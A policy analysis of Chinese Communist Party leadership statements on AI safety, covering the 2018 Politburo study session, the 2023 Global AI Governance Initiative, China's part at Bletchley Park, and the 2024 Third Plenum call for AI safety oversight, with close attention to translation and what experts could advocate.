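# Chinese Communist Party leadership statements on AI safety since 2023

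## How the Party leadership signals policy, and what it had said about AI before October 2023

The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) rules China, and its leaders set the direction that ministries and local governments follow. Since October 2023, those leaders have issued a few statements on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). That month, Xi Jinping, the Party's General Secretary and China's president, introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative. The Party's Central Committee called for AI safety oversight in July 2024, and the Politburo studied AI in April 2025. In 2026, Xi spoke on the subject in Shanghai, and China agreed on an AI dialogue with the United States. These statements bear on how far Chinese scientists and policy scholars can publicly argue for working with other countries to guard against large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems, whether through misuse or loss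 of human control. Judging what the statements changed requires knowing how the Party signals policy and what it had already said about AI by the autumn of 2023.

### Who speaks, and with what authority

The Central Committee, a body of several hundred senior officials, issues the Party's most authoritative policy decisions. The Politburo, about two dozen leaders under Xi, directs the Party between the committee's meetings. On the government side stand the State Council, roughly a cabinet, and the ministries beneath it. For AI the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, has mattered more than most of them. The weight of a text depends largely on its issuer, in roughly this descending order:

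| Kind of text | Issuer | Usual function |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Central Committee | Sets the agenda for Party and government |
| Speech or initiative | Xi Jinping | Gives the general direction, which lower officials will not openly contradict |
| Readout | Politburo, through the state news agency Xinhua | Summarises what the leaders discussed and agreed |
| Ministry document | One ministry or agency, or several together | Ranges from binding regulation to loose guidance |
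| Standards document | Technical bodies such as TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee | Specifies tests and criteria |
| Press article | *People's Daily* and other official newspapers | Explains higher texts to officials and the public |

The order is a rule of thumb, and the categories overlap. For instance, Xi's speech at a Politburo study session reaches the public only in a readout. The highest-ranking texts also tend to be the vaguest, so a company that wants to know how to test a chatbot before release has to look in a standard near the bottom of the table.

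Ideas move between these levels in both directions. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traced several of them in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). He found the first Party call for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in a long Central Committee outline of December 2020. Binding regulations followed, on recommendation algorithms in December 2021 and on synthetic media in November 2022. But the CAC had itself worked to get its favoured issues in front of the Central Committee, so a line in a top-level text may result from an agency's lobbying. Ethics rules for science also moved up from a ministry to the top. The Ministry of Science and Technology released a draft in July 2021, and the Central Committee and the State Council issued a version under their own names in March 2022.

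Sheehan thought that, at least as of July 2023, Xi did not make every important decision on AI, contrary to what many outsiders assume. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other fields but had not done so for the AI rules, and the rules did not handle trade-offs in the uncompromising way typical of his interventions. In Sheehan's account, Xi set goals and others filled in the rest, but nobody would take a decision that directly contradicted his stated wishes. In an interview for *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024), Sheehan said that from the generative AI rules of August 2023 onward, the Politburo and Central Committee wanted a more direct role because they had come to see AI governance as a question of national power and no longer mainly as one of managing public opinion.

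### Readouts and fixed formulations

The public almost never sees a transcript of a leadership meeting. Xinhua publishes a readout, an official summary of a few paragraphs, and its English version is often much shorter than the Chinese. Much of the text consists of fixed formulations, which are phrases that the leadership has approved and that officials repeat from one document to the next. This repetition helps outsiders because when a phrase has stayed the same for years, a new adjective or a missing noun is more likely to be deliberate than it would be in an ordinary speech. Analysts of the 2025 study session, for example, focused on the word "unprecedented", which Xi had applied to AI risks.

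Leaders also signal policy through the order and placement of topics. They treat AI as a public hazard when they list it beside food safety and disaster relief, and as an industry when they list it beside electric cars. Well-known phrases can also serve as arguments. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reported that scholars and policy advisers often invoke the line "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", which turns a concern for security into a reason to build faster.

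This method has limits because issuers condense and polish readouts before publishing them, and a policy can change while its slogan stays the same. When Colville asked what the Party's top leaders understand about AI, Sheehan answered that "we don't really know", and that one can learn a little from whom they listen to.

### Safety or security

The Party's main slogan on AI contains an ambiguous word, *anquan*, which means both safety and security. In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo that China must ensure that AI is *anquan, kekao, kekong*. Xinhua's English report, which the regional news site 东北网 ran as *Xi stresses boosting healthy development of new-generation AI* (2018), has "safe, reliable and controllable", while DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the fuller Chinese readout has "secure, reliable, and controllable". Both translations are defensible. When Xi repeated the slogan in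 April 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University chose "safety" in its translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Graham Webster, who edited DigiChina's *Forum* on that session, remarked that the right English word depends on context and is rarely perfect.

The choice between "safety" and "security" affects the meaning a good deal. AI researchers use "safety" to mean preventing harm from malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. The Party's use of "security" also covers the stability of its own rule. Sheehan (2024) concluded from the context that leaders who used the slogan were for years much more concerned with national security and sovereign control over AI than with the technical safety of the systems. The 2018 readout supports his conclusion. The slogan comes directly after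 a mention of national security, and earlier in the speech Xi said he wanted core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". The word *kekong*, "controllable", also appears in the phrase *zizhu kekong*, which DigiChina explains as independence from troublesome foreign suppliers or interference.

Lower bodies used *anquan* in similarly broad ways. DigiChina's *Translation* of excerpts from an "AI Security White Paper" by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, lists cybersecurity, data, algorithmic and information security risks. The early algorithm regulations required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations, which Sheehan says were meant to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or that infringed on citizens' economic and social rights. The word's presence in a leadership text is therefore weak evidence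 of which meaning was intended. Where the meaning is unclear, *anquan* is best translated as "safety/security".

### From the 2018 study session to the spring of 2023

Xi used the slogan on 31 October 2018, at the Politburo's first collective study session on AI. Under Xi, collective study sessions take place roughly every six weeks. An outside expert usually lectures, the members discuss, and Xi gives a speech. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, Party functionaries pick the expert and work on the lecture with him, and there can be three dress rehearsals. One professor who spoke in 2013 said the preparation took more than three months. ChinaTalk's anonymous author concluded that the sessions mostly settle and broadcast views the leader already holds. DigiChina cites the scholar Yiyi Lu, who named further uses, including building consensus at the top and sending signals to officials below.

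Gao Wen gave the lecture. He was a computer scientist at Peking University and sat on the committee that advised on the government's 2017 AI plan. Judging by the readout, Xi's speech was overwhelmingly about development: basic research, talent, industrial upgrading and better public services. Two sentences near the end dealt with risk. In the first, Xi asked for analysis and prevention of potential risks and used the slogan. In the second, he asked for research on legal, ethical and social questions, and for corresponding laws and ethical principles. He mentioned no particular danger, and the readout has no passage on international cooperation.

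Still, others built on those two sentences. In June 2019 an expert committee attached to the science ministry included "secure/safe and controllable" among its eight principles for AI governance. CAICT's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written with a research arm of the retailer JD, refers to the 2018 session and Xi's role in it in the first lines of its preface. Tan Tieniu, a computer vision professor, likewise began a lecture to the standing committee of the national legislature with the importance Xi had attached to AI (*Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). A writer or speaker who starts this way presents their proposals as a contribution to work the leader has already ordered.

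In 2021, Gao went much further than the readout. He was the last of seven authors of a paper on risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or beyond the human level. In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) traced the danger to three sources: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that people might be unable to control. They proposed assessing a system by its capabilities, motives and behaviour. For the research stage, they recommended better theoretical verification, interpretable models, technical standards and strict limits on the values built into a system. For the stage of use, they recommended safeguards against human-caused failures and careful selection of the system's motives. They also considered a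 system that repeatedly improves itself until it far surpasses human intelligence. In a passage that Sheehan translates, they wrote that without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Their last recommendations included more international cooperation.

There is not enough evidence to conclude that the Politburo heard all this in 2018. The paper appeared more than two years after the lecture, the Party does not publish the lectures, and Gao was still describing AGI as a distant possibility at a Shanghai conference in 2024. The paper does show that a scientist with access to the leadership could put his name to a catastrophic scenario in a Chinese engineering journal when the leaders' own texts contained nothing similar.

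A similar concern entered an official document a few months later. On 25 September 2021 the science ministry's expert committee published "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence". One of its six basic norms was to ensure that AI always remains under human control. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's paraphrase, people should keep full decision-making power, be free to refuse an AI service or withdraw from it, and be able to suspend an AI system at any time. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) includes a translator's note that the document specified no enforcement or punishments. Sheehan called it soft law from a single ministry, which need not represent the leadership's views. Xi's initiative of October 2023 nevertheless contained the same demand for human control.

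The Politburo returned to AI risk on 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, in a meeting on the economy. In a literal translation, it wanted officials to attach importance to developing general AI, create an ecosystem for innovation, and attach importance to guarding against risks. English versions of the last clause vary. Xinhua's *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023) has "ward off risks", while its longer report, *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023), has "remaining on high alert against risks". CGTN's *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023) has "pay attention to risk prevention". "High alert" is too strong, because the Chinese text, printed beside Heide's translation in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, uses the same verb, *zhongshi*, for both the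 development and the risks.

Jiang and Feng reported in the *South China Morning Post* that no earlier Politburo statement had mentioned AGI. That also depends on the translation, because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean AGI in the Silicon Valley sense or merely general-purpose AI. Heide notes that the state-run *Economic Daily* explained it as a system with universality, autonomy, creativity and the ability to learn. *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, by Irene and Westgarth, left open what the Politburo meant by preventing risks. The Politburo's sentence on general AI follows one on electric vehicles and charging stations, in a paragraph on industry. The same readout has a separate paragraph on risks in "key areas", which covers small banks, housing and local government debt but does not mention AI. This placement suggests that in April 2023 the leaders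 treated general AI mainly as an industry to build, while cautioning about its risks.

Even so, the caution had some effect. Within weeks the Beijing city government issued two plans for general AI. Most of the measures that Heide describes concerned computing power, data and research. But the city also wanted independent bodies to develop ways to evaluate models, and showed interest in "intent alignment", research on making systems do what people intend.

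A month later, on 30 May, Xi chaired a meeting of the Party's National Security Commission. Xinhua's *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023) reported a call to safeguard political security and "improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence". Heide quotes what seems to be the same line as a call for better "AI safety governance". Xinhua's "security" fits the context better, since political security and internet data are old concerns of the censors and the security services. PBS's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* noted that the meeting followed a warning by American scientists and technology executives about AI's danger to humankind, but Xinhua's report does not link the two.

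### What experts can safely advocate

Professors have more influence on AI policy in China than a reader used to American debates, which executives dominate, would expect. Sheehan judges that Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate than their American counterparts. The government fills its advisory bodies with academics and consults them as it develops policy. The CAC often uses scholars from think tanks under other ministries when it drafts regulations, and professors at Peking and Tsinghua universities advised on the AI rules. Academics can also influence what the rules cover. After academics and journalists documented how algorithms drove food delivery workers into dangerous schedules, the 2021 recommendation rules came to include protections for such workers.

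A lecture to the Politburo is weaker evidence of the lecturer's influence than it appears, because the organisers, according to ChinaTalk, choose lecturers to deliver what Xi expects. If so, Gao's selection in 2018 is some evidence of Xi's preferences but little evidence that Gao changed them.

Room for advocacy here means the range of proposals that Chinese experts can make publicly under their own names without visible penalty, and it varies by subject. Sheehan wrote in 2023 that the bounds of discussion on Taiwan were extremely narrow and that the list of sensitive subjects had kept growing under Xi. He considered AI regulation relatively open because it was technical and because it was new enough that ministries and state firms had not yet spent decades defending their interests in it. Even so, he wrote, few participants would go against the prevailing ideology, and a proposal that contravened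 Xi's expressed wishes had no chance of success. Sheehan was writing about rules for AI inside China. Cooperation with foreign governments, especially Washington, involves diplomacy and national security, so the room for advocacy there may well be smaller.

Several kinds of evidence can show which proposals experts are allowed to make. The simplest is named authorship, which shows that the writer and the publisher both thought a proposal acceptable at the time. Publication in the Party press is stronger evidence, because its editors answer to the Party. Remaining in office also counts. Three years after the AGI paper, Gao still directed a major laboratory and sat on high-level advisory bodies. Official adoption is the strongest evidence that a proposal was permissible, but it does not show that the expert persuaded anyone, since he may have correctly guessed what the leaders already wanted.

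All of this evidence is skewed towards successful and eminent people. It omits private warnings and articles that their authors decided not to write, and a junior researcher may not have been able to say what Gao could. Still, it is fairly clear that by 2021 a well-placed scientist could warn in print of catastrophe from AGI and recommend international cooperation against it, even though the 2018 readout had not mentioned such cooperation.

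## The Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of governments in China's overseas infrastructure and trade programme. *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (Xi, 2023) lists eight steps that China would take for its partners, with only two sentences on AI, under the fifth step, on science and technology. Xi said China would put forward the Initiative at the forum and offered dialogue with other countries on the "sound, orderly and secure" development of AI. He did not mention any danger from AI or the need for human control over it. Both appear in the separate text of the Initiative, which the Cyberspace Administration released the same day.

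Some of the Initiative's wording had appeared two months earlier, in Xi's August speech to a summit of BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. According to the text in "The World and Japan" Database (2023), he called for joint efforts against AI risks and for governance frameworks with broad consensus, to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable and equitable". This added "equitable" to the 2018 slogan. China Daily's *Xi says BRICS important force in shaping int'l landscape* (2023) reports that he also called for an international mechanism in which all countries could take part. The Initiative repeats the longer slogan in a sentence that begins "we reaffirm" in Chinese but "we call on" in the official English. Xi had therefore already endorsed international cooperation against AI risk in general terms, and the Initiative added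 the detail.

Five days after the forum, China's ambassador to the United Nations sent the Initiative to the Secretary-General and asked him to circulate it (Zhang 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). The UN distributed it on 30 October as General Assembly document A/78/565. Member states can circulate their own texts, so the document number does not mean that the Assembly debated or endorsed the Initiative. China listed it under agenda items on development and information security, as one would expect, but also under items on the criminal use of information technology and the convention that bans biological weapons. The Initiative contains nothing on biological weapons, so Chinese diplomats may have had its clause on terrorist misuse in mind, or they may just have wanted more readers.

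### The chip rules of the day before

On 17 October, the day before Xi's speech, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes three rules. The first, effective from 16 November, added a limit on "performance density" to stop suppliers from designing chips around the older threshold. It also required a licence for sales of controlled chips to any company headquartered in China and to its subsidiaries abroad. The second rule covered more types of chip-making equipment. The third immediately put 13 Chinese entities that develop advanced chips on a trade blacklist.

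The Initiative's timing influenced how people interpreted it. *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), in the Party-run Global Times, presented it as an open alternative to an American "blockade" and also quoted the Chinese Commerce Ministry's protest against the new American controls. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) interpreted the Initiative's opposition to coercive measures as a reference to those controls.

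Chatham House was probably right about the target, but the clause is unlikely to be a response to the rules of 17 October. Officials are unlikely to have drafted eleven clauses in two languages overnight, and the United States had imposed the original controls a year earlier, on 7 October 2022. In his forum speech Xi also opposed unilateral sanctions, decoupling and supply chain disruption, in a passage unrelated to AI. The objection is part of China's general trade diplomacy, so China would probably keep raising it after any one set of chip rules ended.

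### The risk clauses

The Initiative has three opening paragraphs and eleven clauses, with language on risk scattered throughout. The official English version, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), states that AI brings "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" and that its governance "bears on the future of humanity". The Chinese version is slightly milder about the risks, which it describes as "hard to foresee", and stronger about governance, using the word "fate" instead of "future". The opening also calls on countries to put equal emphasis on development and security. China does not present risk as a reason to slow development anywhere in the text.

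Most of the measures familiar to safety researchers are in the fifth clause. China proposes a system of testing and assessment by risk level, with stricter management for riskier systems and "agile governance", meaning rules that regulators adjust as the technology changes. Under the rest of the clause, developers should make AI easier to explain and predict, improve their data, "ensure that AI always remains under human control", and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. The Initiative does not define the risk levels, specify who would do the testing, or set a threshold above which a system would be too dangerous to release.

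Under the third clause, countries should work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, "extreme forces" and transnational criminal groups. All countries, "especially major countries", which include China as well as the United States, should also be prudent and responsible with military AI. The clause contains no ban and no way to check what armed forces are doing. Under the tenth clause, states should develop technologies for governing AI and use AI to prevent AI risks, which gives technical safety research some official backing. Other clauses cover privacy, discrimination and ethics review.

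These clauses do not single out the most capable general-purpose systems. The demand for human control applies equally to a driverless bus and a hypothetical superintelligent system. The Initiative gives no example of how people might lose control of the most capable systems.

### How a committee's phrase became the leader's

The phrase on human control came from the 2021 ethical norms of the science ministry's expert committee, where CSET's translation has almost the same wording. In its June 2019 principles, which DigiChina translated as *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, the committee wanted AI systems to become auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy. The Chinese text of the Initiative lists the same four qualities in the same order. Both documents also include agile governance and respect for each country's own practices. Much of the Initiative's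 language on risk therefore originated with an expert advisory body, although the published texts do not show who carried it over.

In the norms, the phrase about human control came at the end of a list of users' rights. The Initiative has no such list and places human control among the technical duties of developers. The change brings it closer to the safety researcher's problem of keeping a powerful system under control, and further from consumer protection.

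Sheehan concludes that the Initiative made the phrase a principle endorsed by the top leadership. This mattered mainly for other ministries, which had little reason to follow a document from a committee under the science ministry but would not openly dispute the wording of an initiative that Xi had announced. Researchers who wanted funding or attention for work on loss of control could now present it as a contribution to Xi's initiative, much as CAICT had done with the 2018 study session. Chinese diplomats could also present the phrase to foreign governments as China's position. But the Initiative placed no legal duty on developers, because it is a set of proposals to other countries, without penalties or an agency to enforce it.

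It is harder to tell how much the phrase mattered to the leaders themselves. Xi did not use it in his speech. On the same day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed the Initiative's "core components" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The list includes testing by risk level, opposition to exclusive groups, help for developing countries and a UN institution, but not human control. It also leaves out unilateral coercive measures, which China plainly cared about a great deal, so the omission of human control is weak evidence that the ministry thought it unimportant.

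At a week of TC260 meetings in early November, Gao Lin, who headed the Cyberspace Administration's cybersecurity coordination bureau, suggested treating the Initiative as a guiding framework for standards and making it a key part of international exchanges. He also wanted research and discussion of it at major events, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting.

### The rights clauses

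In the fourth clause, China calls for all countries, regardless of size, strength or social system, to have equal rights to develop and use AI. It also calls for shared knowledge and for AI technologies to be available under open-source terms. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", and disrupting the global AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". An exclusive group would be an alliance that shares technology or sets rules among its members while holding others back. "Unilateral coercive measures" is a diplomatic term for sanctions and similar restrictions that a state imposes without UN authority, and China counts the American chip controls among them.

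The Chinese text differs from the English in several places. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), which prints both versions, shows these differences:

| Subject | Official English | Chinese, in literal translation |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries' AI development | Opposes groups formed "to obstruct" it | Opposes "maliciously" obstructing it |
| Supply chain | Opposes "disrupting" it | Opposes "maliciously" cutting it off |
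| Open source | "We call for" it | "Encourage" it |
| Manipulating opinion abroad | Opposes using AI technologies for it | Opposes using an advantage in AI technology for it |
| Selling AI abroad | Obey the other country's laws | Obey its laws and accept its jurisdiction |

The Chinese wording in the fourth row refers more clearly than the English to whichever country leads in AI. "Maliciously" matters more for experts because it leaves a little room to argue that a restriction is not malicious if it has a genuine safety purpose and binds the country proposing it as much as everyone else. Relying on that argument would be risky, since Chinese officials called the Commerce Department's controls bullying even though the department had justified them on national security grounds.

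The open-source line is also hard to reconcile with the clause on terrorists. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it. The Initiative makes no exception for dangerous models. Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* records that Fu, a well-connected former vice foreign minister, argued around the Paris AI summit of February 2025 that open source had risks but helped people find and fix safety vulnerabilities quickly. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio objected that bad actors could misuse open models, though he agreed that openness made problems easier to identify. Fu's remarks suggest that Chinese experts could discuss the risks of open source, but they are no evidence that an expert could safely call for restrictions on it.

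### The institutional clauses

In the ninth clause, China favours wide participation, consensus and a gradual approach. Countries would follow the technology closely, assess risks, exchange views on policy and share best practices, "with full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Under a consensus rule, any determined government can block a decision, and respect for national differences makes it hard to hold a country to a common standard. These procedures would work for a body that compares risk assessments, but much less well for one that inspects laboratories or orders a developer to stop.

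In the final clause, China calls for developing countries to have a stronger voice and promises cooperation and assistance to narrow the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it. China also supports establishing an international institution to govern AI, but only to the extent of "discussions within the United Nations framework". The clause does not specify the institution's powers, membership or timetable.

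Industry analyst Ma Jihua explained the reasoning to Global Times, saying that countries that lag in AI should help set the rules instead of watching or having to obey rules made by others. The argument suited the governments at the Belt and Road Forum. It also served China, which has more support in the General Assembly than in a meeting of rich democracies. China kept working on this clause for years. Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026) describes a meeting on AI capacity-building at UN headquarters in May 2026, which China and Zambia co-chaired and more than 120 representatives attended. China has also led the creation of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

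### Bletchley Park

Two weeks after the forum, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, on 1 and 2 November. Britain's invitation to China was contentious at home. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged Rishi Sunak to reconsider, but he maintained that a serious AI strategy required at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. As late as 30 October, Chatham House thought China might still withdraw, partly because of the new chip rules.

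China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, to the summit. He offered more dialogue on AI safety "with all sides", but much of what he said came from the Initiative. Coulter, Sandle and James, reporting for Reuters, quote him on open source and on the equal right of all countries to develop AI, in wording close to the fourth clause. RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) quotes the clause on people-centred development. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reports that the delegation promoted the Initiative and called for a larger role for developing countries.

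China then joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which was much more specific about frontier AI risk than Xi's text. The signatories named highly capable general-purpose models as a particular source of danger, through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but not to limit development. Each country would make its own policies, and the passages on national circumstances and the development gap are close to the Initiative.

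On the second day, Sunak announced an agreement on testing new AI models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists eleven government participants, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Singapore, and ten companies, but not China. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues reported that day that Chinese representatives had not been included in the talks. The next day, the Chinese science ministry contradicted this, saying Wu had attended the ministerial meeting, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023). The ministry would not explain why China had not backed the testing agreement. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, had said beforehand that China's presence might not be appropriate in some sessions for "like-minded countries". It remains unclear whether China declined to join the agreement or never had the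 chance.

China's conduct can be read as a sign that its leaders had come to share the concern about extreme risks. Xi's text included the demand for human control before the summit began. That same month, prominent Chinese scientists were publicly warning of catastrophe, including Xue Lan, who chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms. NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023) reported that Michelle Donelan, the British technology minister, called China's attendance a "massive" gesture.

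The other reading is that China signed to avoid exclusion. Sheehan points out that the declaration imposed no new requirements and that Chinese officials had repeatedly worried about being excluded from international governance. Signing kept China in the discussions whether or not its leaders believed every sentence. Wu's emphasis on equal rights fits this reading, and the worry proved reasonable on the second day, when a smaller group formed around safety testing.

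China could easily have had both motives. Attending and signing required so little of China that we cannot tell from them which motive was stronger, and Sheehan also left the question open. But the signature was useful to Chinese experts whatever the reason for it. Their own government had now signed a text containing the word "catastrophic", so a scholar who used the word afterwards could point to an official commitment to study the danger.

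### What an expert could cite, and what would look suspect

No authority published a list of proposals acceptable under the Initiative. The rough assessments below of common proposals for international cooperation are therefore based on the Initiative's wording and on how officials used it.

| Proposal | Helpful wording | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research on keeping advanced AI under control | Human control; technological cooperation | Few |
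| Common methods for testing dangerous abilities | Testing by risk level; sharing best practices | Serious if a closed group sets the tests |
| Cooperation against terrorist misuse | The clause on terrorists and criminals | Conflict with open source if it requires limits on release |
| A UN body for AI risk | Support for UN discussions | Respect for national differences, if the body has powers of inspection |
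| Chip restrictions as a safety measure | None | Unilateral coercive measures; disruption of the supply chain |

The Initiative probably protected experts more than it gave them new ideas, and scholars less eminent than Gao Wen would have benefited most from that protection. Some experts adopted the official framing for work that went beyond it. Tsinghua University's consultation draft *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* ("Global AI Governance and the China Plan") classifies questions of AI safety by separating risks to human survival, a category the Initiative lacks, from ordinary risks.

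It is less clear whether the Initiative would allow a deal between only the United States and China. The Initiative objects to groups that obstruct other countries' development, so the two governments could exchange test results or agree on emergency contacts without violating it. If they agreed to keep the most powerful systems for themselves, they would violate the principle of equal rights, even if their motive was to prevent a catastrophe. An expert could defend the first kind of agreement by citing the passage on the special responsibility of major countries, although that passage concerns only military AI.

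Supply restrictions present the greatest difficulty. Some safety proposals rely on controlling advanced chips, for example by denying them to developers who fail a safety test. Because the United States and its allies control so much of the supply, a Chinese scholar who supported such a proposal would seem to be endorsing the American chip controls. The scholar's best chance would be to propose limits agreed at the UN that bind every country equally. Even then, critics could object that equal limits would preserve the American lead, and they too could cite the Initiative.

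## The Third Plenum's call for AI safety oversight, July 2024

Xi had addressed the 2023 Initiative mainly to other governments. Nine months later, the Central Committee directed a call for AI safety oversight at Chinese officials. The committee met from 15 to 18 July 2024 for its Third Plenum, which usually sets the reform agenda for a five-year term, and adopted a decision on the last day. Xinhua published the text on 21 July as *Resolution of CPC Central Committee on further deepening reform comprehensively* (2024). According to China Brief's *Wolf Worriers* (2024), it has about 20,000 Chinese characters and contains 60 tasks and 336 reform measures. The Party set a 2029 deadline for all of them. The call for AI safety oversight takes up half a sentence in the 51st task.

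### One clause, two translations

In the official English version of the *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), the Central Committee promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, translates this more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

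In English, "oversight" can mean as little as a committee that receives reports. The Chinese word, *jianguan*, usually refers to what a bank or food regulator does, so it suggests rules, inspections and an agency with authority over companies. But "ensure" is stronger than the Chinese text, which commits the Party to building a system but not to any result. Chinese nouns do not mark the plural, so the leaders may have wanted one national system or several under different ministries.

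The Chinese sentence, printed beside the English in Bit Wise's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, uses *anquan* twice, first in a clause about strengthening cybersecurity and then in the AI clause. The Party's translators wrote "security" in the first and "safety" in the second, which suggests that they saw a difference. But two scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body, used the same Chinese words as the AI clause in the title of a journal article, and the English title has "security" (Zhang and Li (2025), *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*).

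The verb may be more informative. AI oversight is the only thing in the 51st task that the leaders promise to create; the rest of the task promises to improve, refine or strengthen things that already exist. In a separate task they promise only to "improve" the mechanisms for generative AI, which China had regulated since August 2023. They apparently did not think those rules already provided the oversight they wanted.

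### The argument from placement

The leaders mention AI four times in the decision:

| Task | What they promise | What they list beside AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8, new industries | Better policies for developing AI as a strategic industry | Aerospace, new energy, biomedicine, quantum technology |
| 28, Belt and Road | International platforms for cooperation | Green development, energy, taxation, disaster mitigation |
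| 40, cyberspace | Better mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI | Online public opinion, protection of minors |
| 51, public security | A new oversight system for AI safety | Disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, biosafety, cybersecurity |

The clause is in the part of the decision on national security, in a task that deals mostly with emergencies and threats to public health, so Sheehan infers that the leaders meant large-scale threats to public safety, comparable to natural or industrial disasters. Because generative AI is covered separately in the task on cyberspace, he is confident that the clause does not concern politically unacceptable content. In September 2024 he told Colville that no policy document at this level had previously referred directly to AI safety as a matter of public safety. He added that the decision and some of the later explanations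 put AI in the same category as large industrial accidents or used the same vocabulary for both.

The earlier leadership texts partly support him. In April 2023, the Politburo mentioned general AI right after electric vehicles, in a paragraph on industry. In July 2024, the leaders still listed AI among the strategic industries, but they also listed it among the hazards.

It is harder to tell from the placement which AI hazards the leaders had in mind. Spoiled food, faulty medicines and factory accidents kill people without threatening humanity as a whole, and a dangerous driverless taxi would fit on that list as easily as a model that escapes human control. Of the other items, biosafety most clearly includes the risk of a worldwide catastrophe. The leaders ask for "monitoring, early warning, and risk prevention and control" for biosafety, but they give no such detail for AI.

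The topic closest to AI oversight in the text is cybersecurity, which appears in the same sentence. If officials treated the two as linked, AI oversight could come to mean mainly protecting models and data from attack. In October 2025, legislators added an article on AI to China's Cybersecurity Law, including a call for safety/security oversight, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

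The way the Party drafted the decision is another reason for caution. China Brief describes a team of about 70 people who began work in December 2023 and drew on 78 research reports from 55 central departments and other bodies. In such a text, a clause's position may depend on who proposed it. A suggestion from officials responsible for emergencies, for example, would naturally appear beside disaster relief. The AI clause's placement is therefore good evidence that the leadership had accepted AI as a public hazard, but it does little to show that the leadership was thinking of the most capable systems in particular.

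### How officials explained the clause

Official explanations followed within weeks. According to Sheehan, an explainer that accompanied the decision mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but did not explicitly mention frontier AI risk. Job losses and breaches of privacy do not call for disaster relief, so these concerns fit poorly with the argument from placement.

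An opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came much closer to safety researchers' concerns. It stressed the potential dangers of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for the "safety and controllability of general-purpose large models" (Sheehan's translation). The article does not bind any ministry, but it is strong evidence that an expert could publicly connect the plenum's call for AI safety oversight with frontier AI risk.

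The Party also published study materials to help officials understand the decision. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that specialises in AI safety, says in *AI Policy in China* that Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body, co-edited them. The section on AI emphasises forward-looking prevention and minimising risks. It treats AI safety as a matter of public safety and national security, alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. This classification makes it less likely that the clause's place in the decision was accidental. The section also favourably mentions the European Union's AI legislation, the international AI safety summits and some American safety standards.

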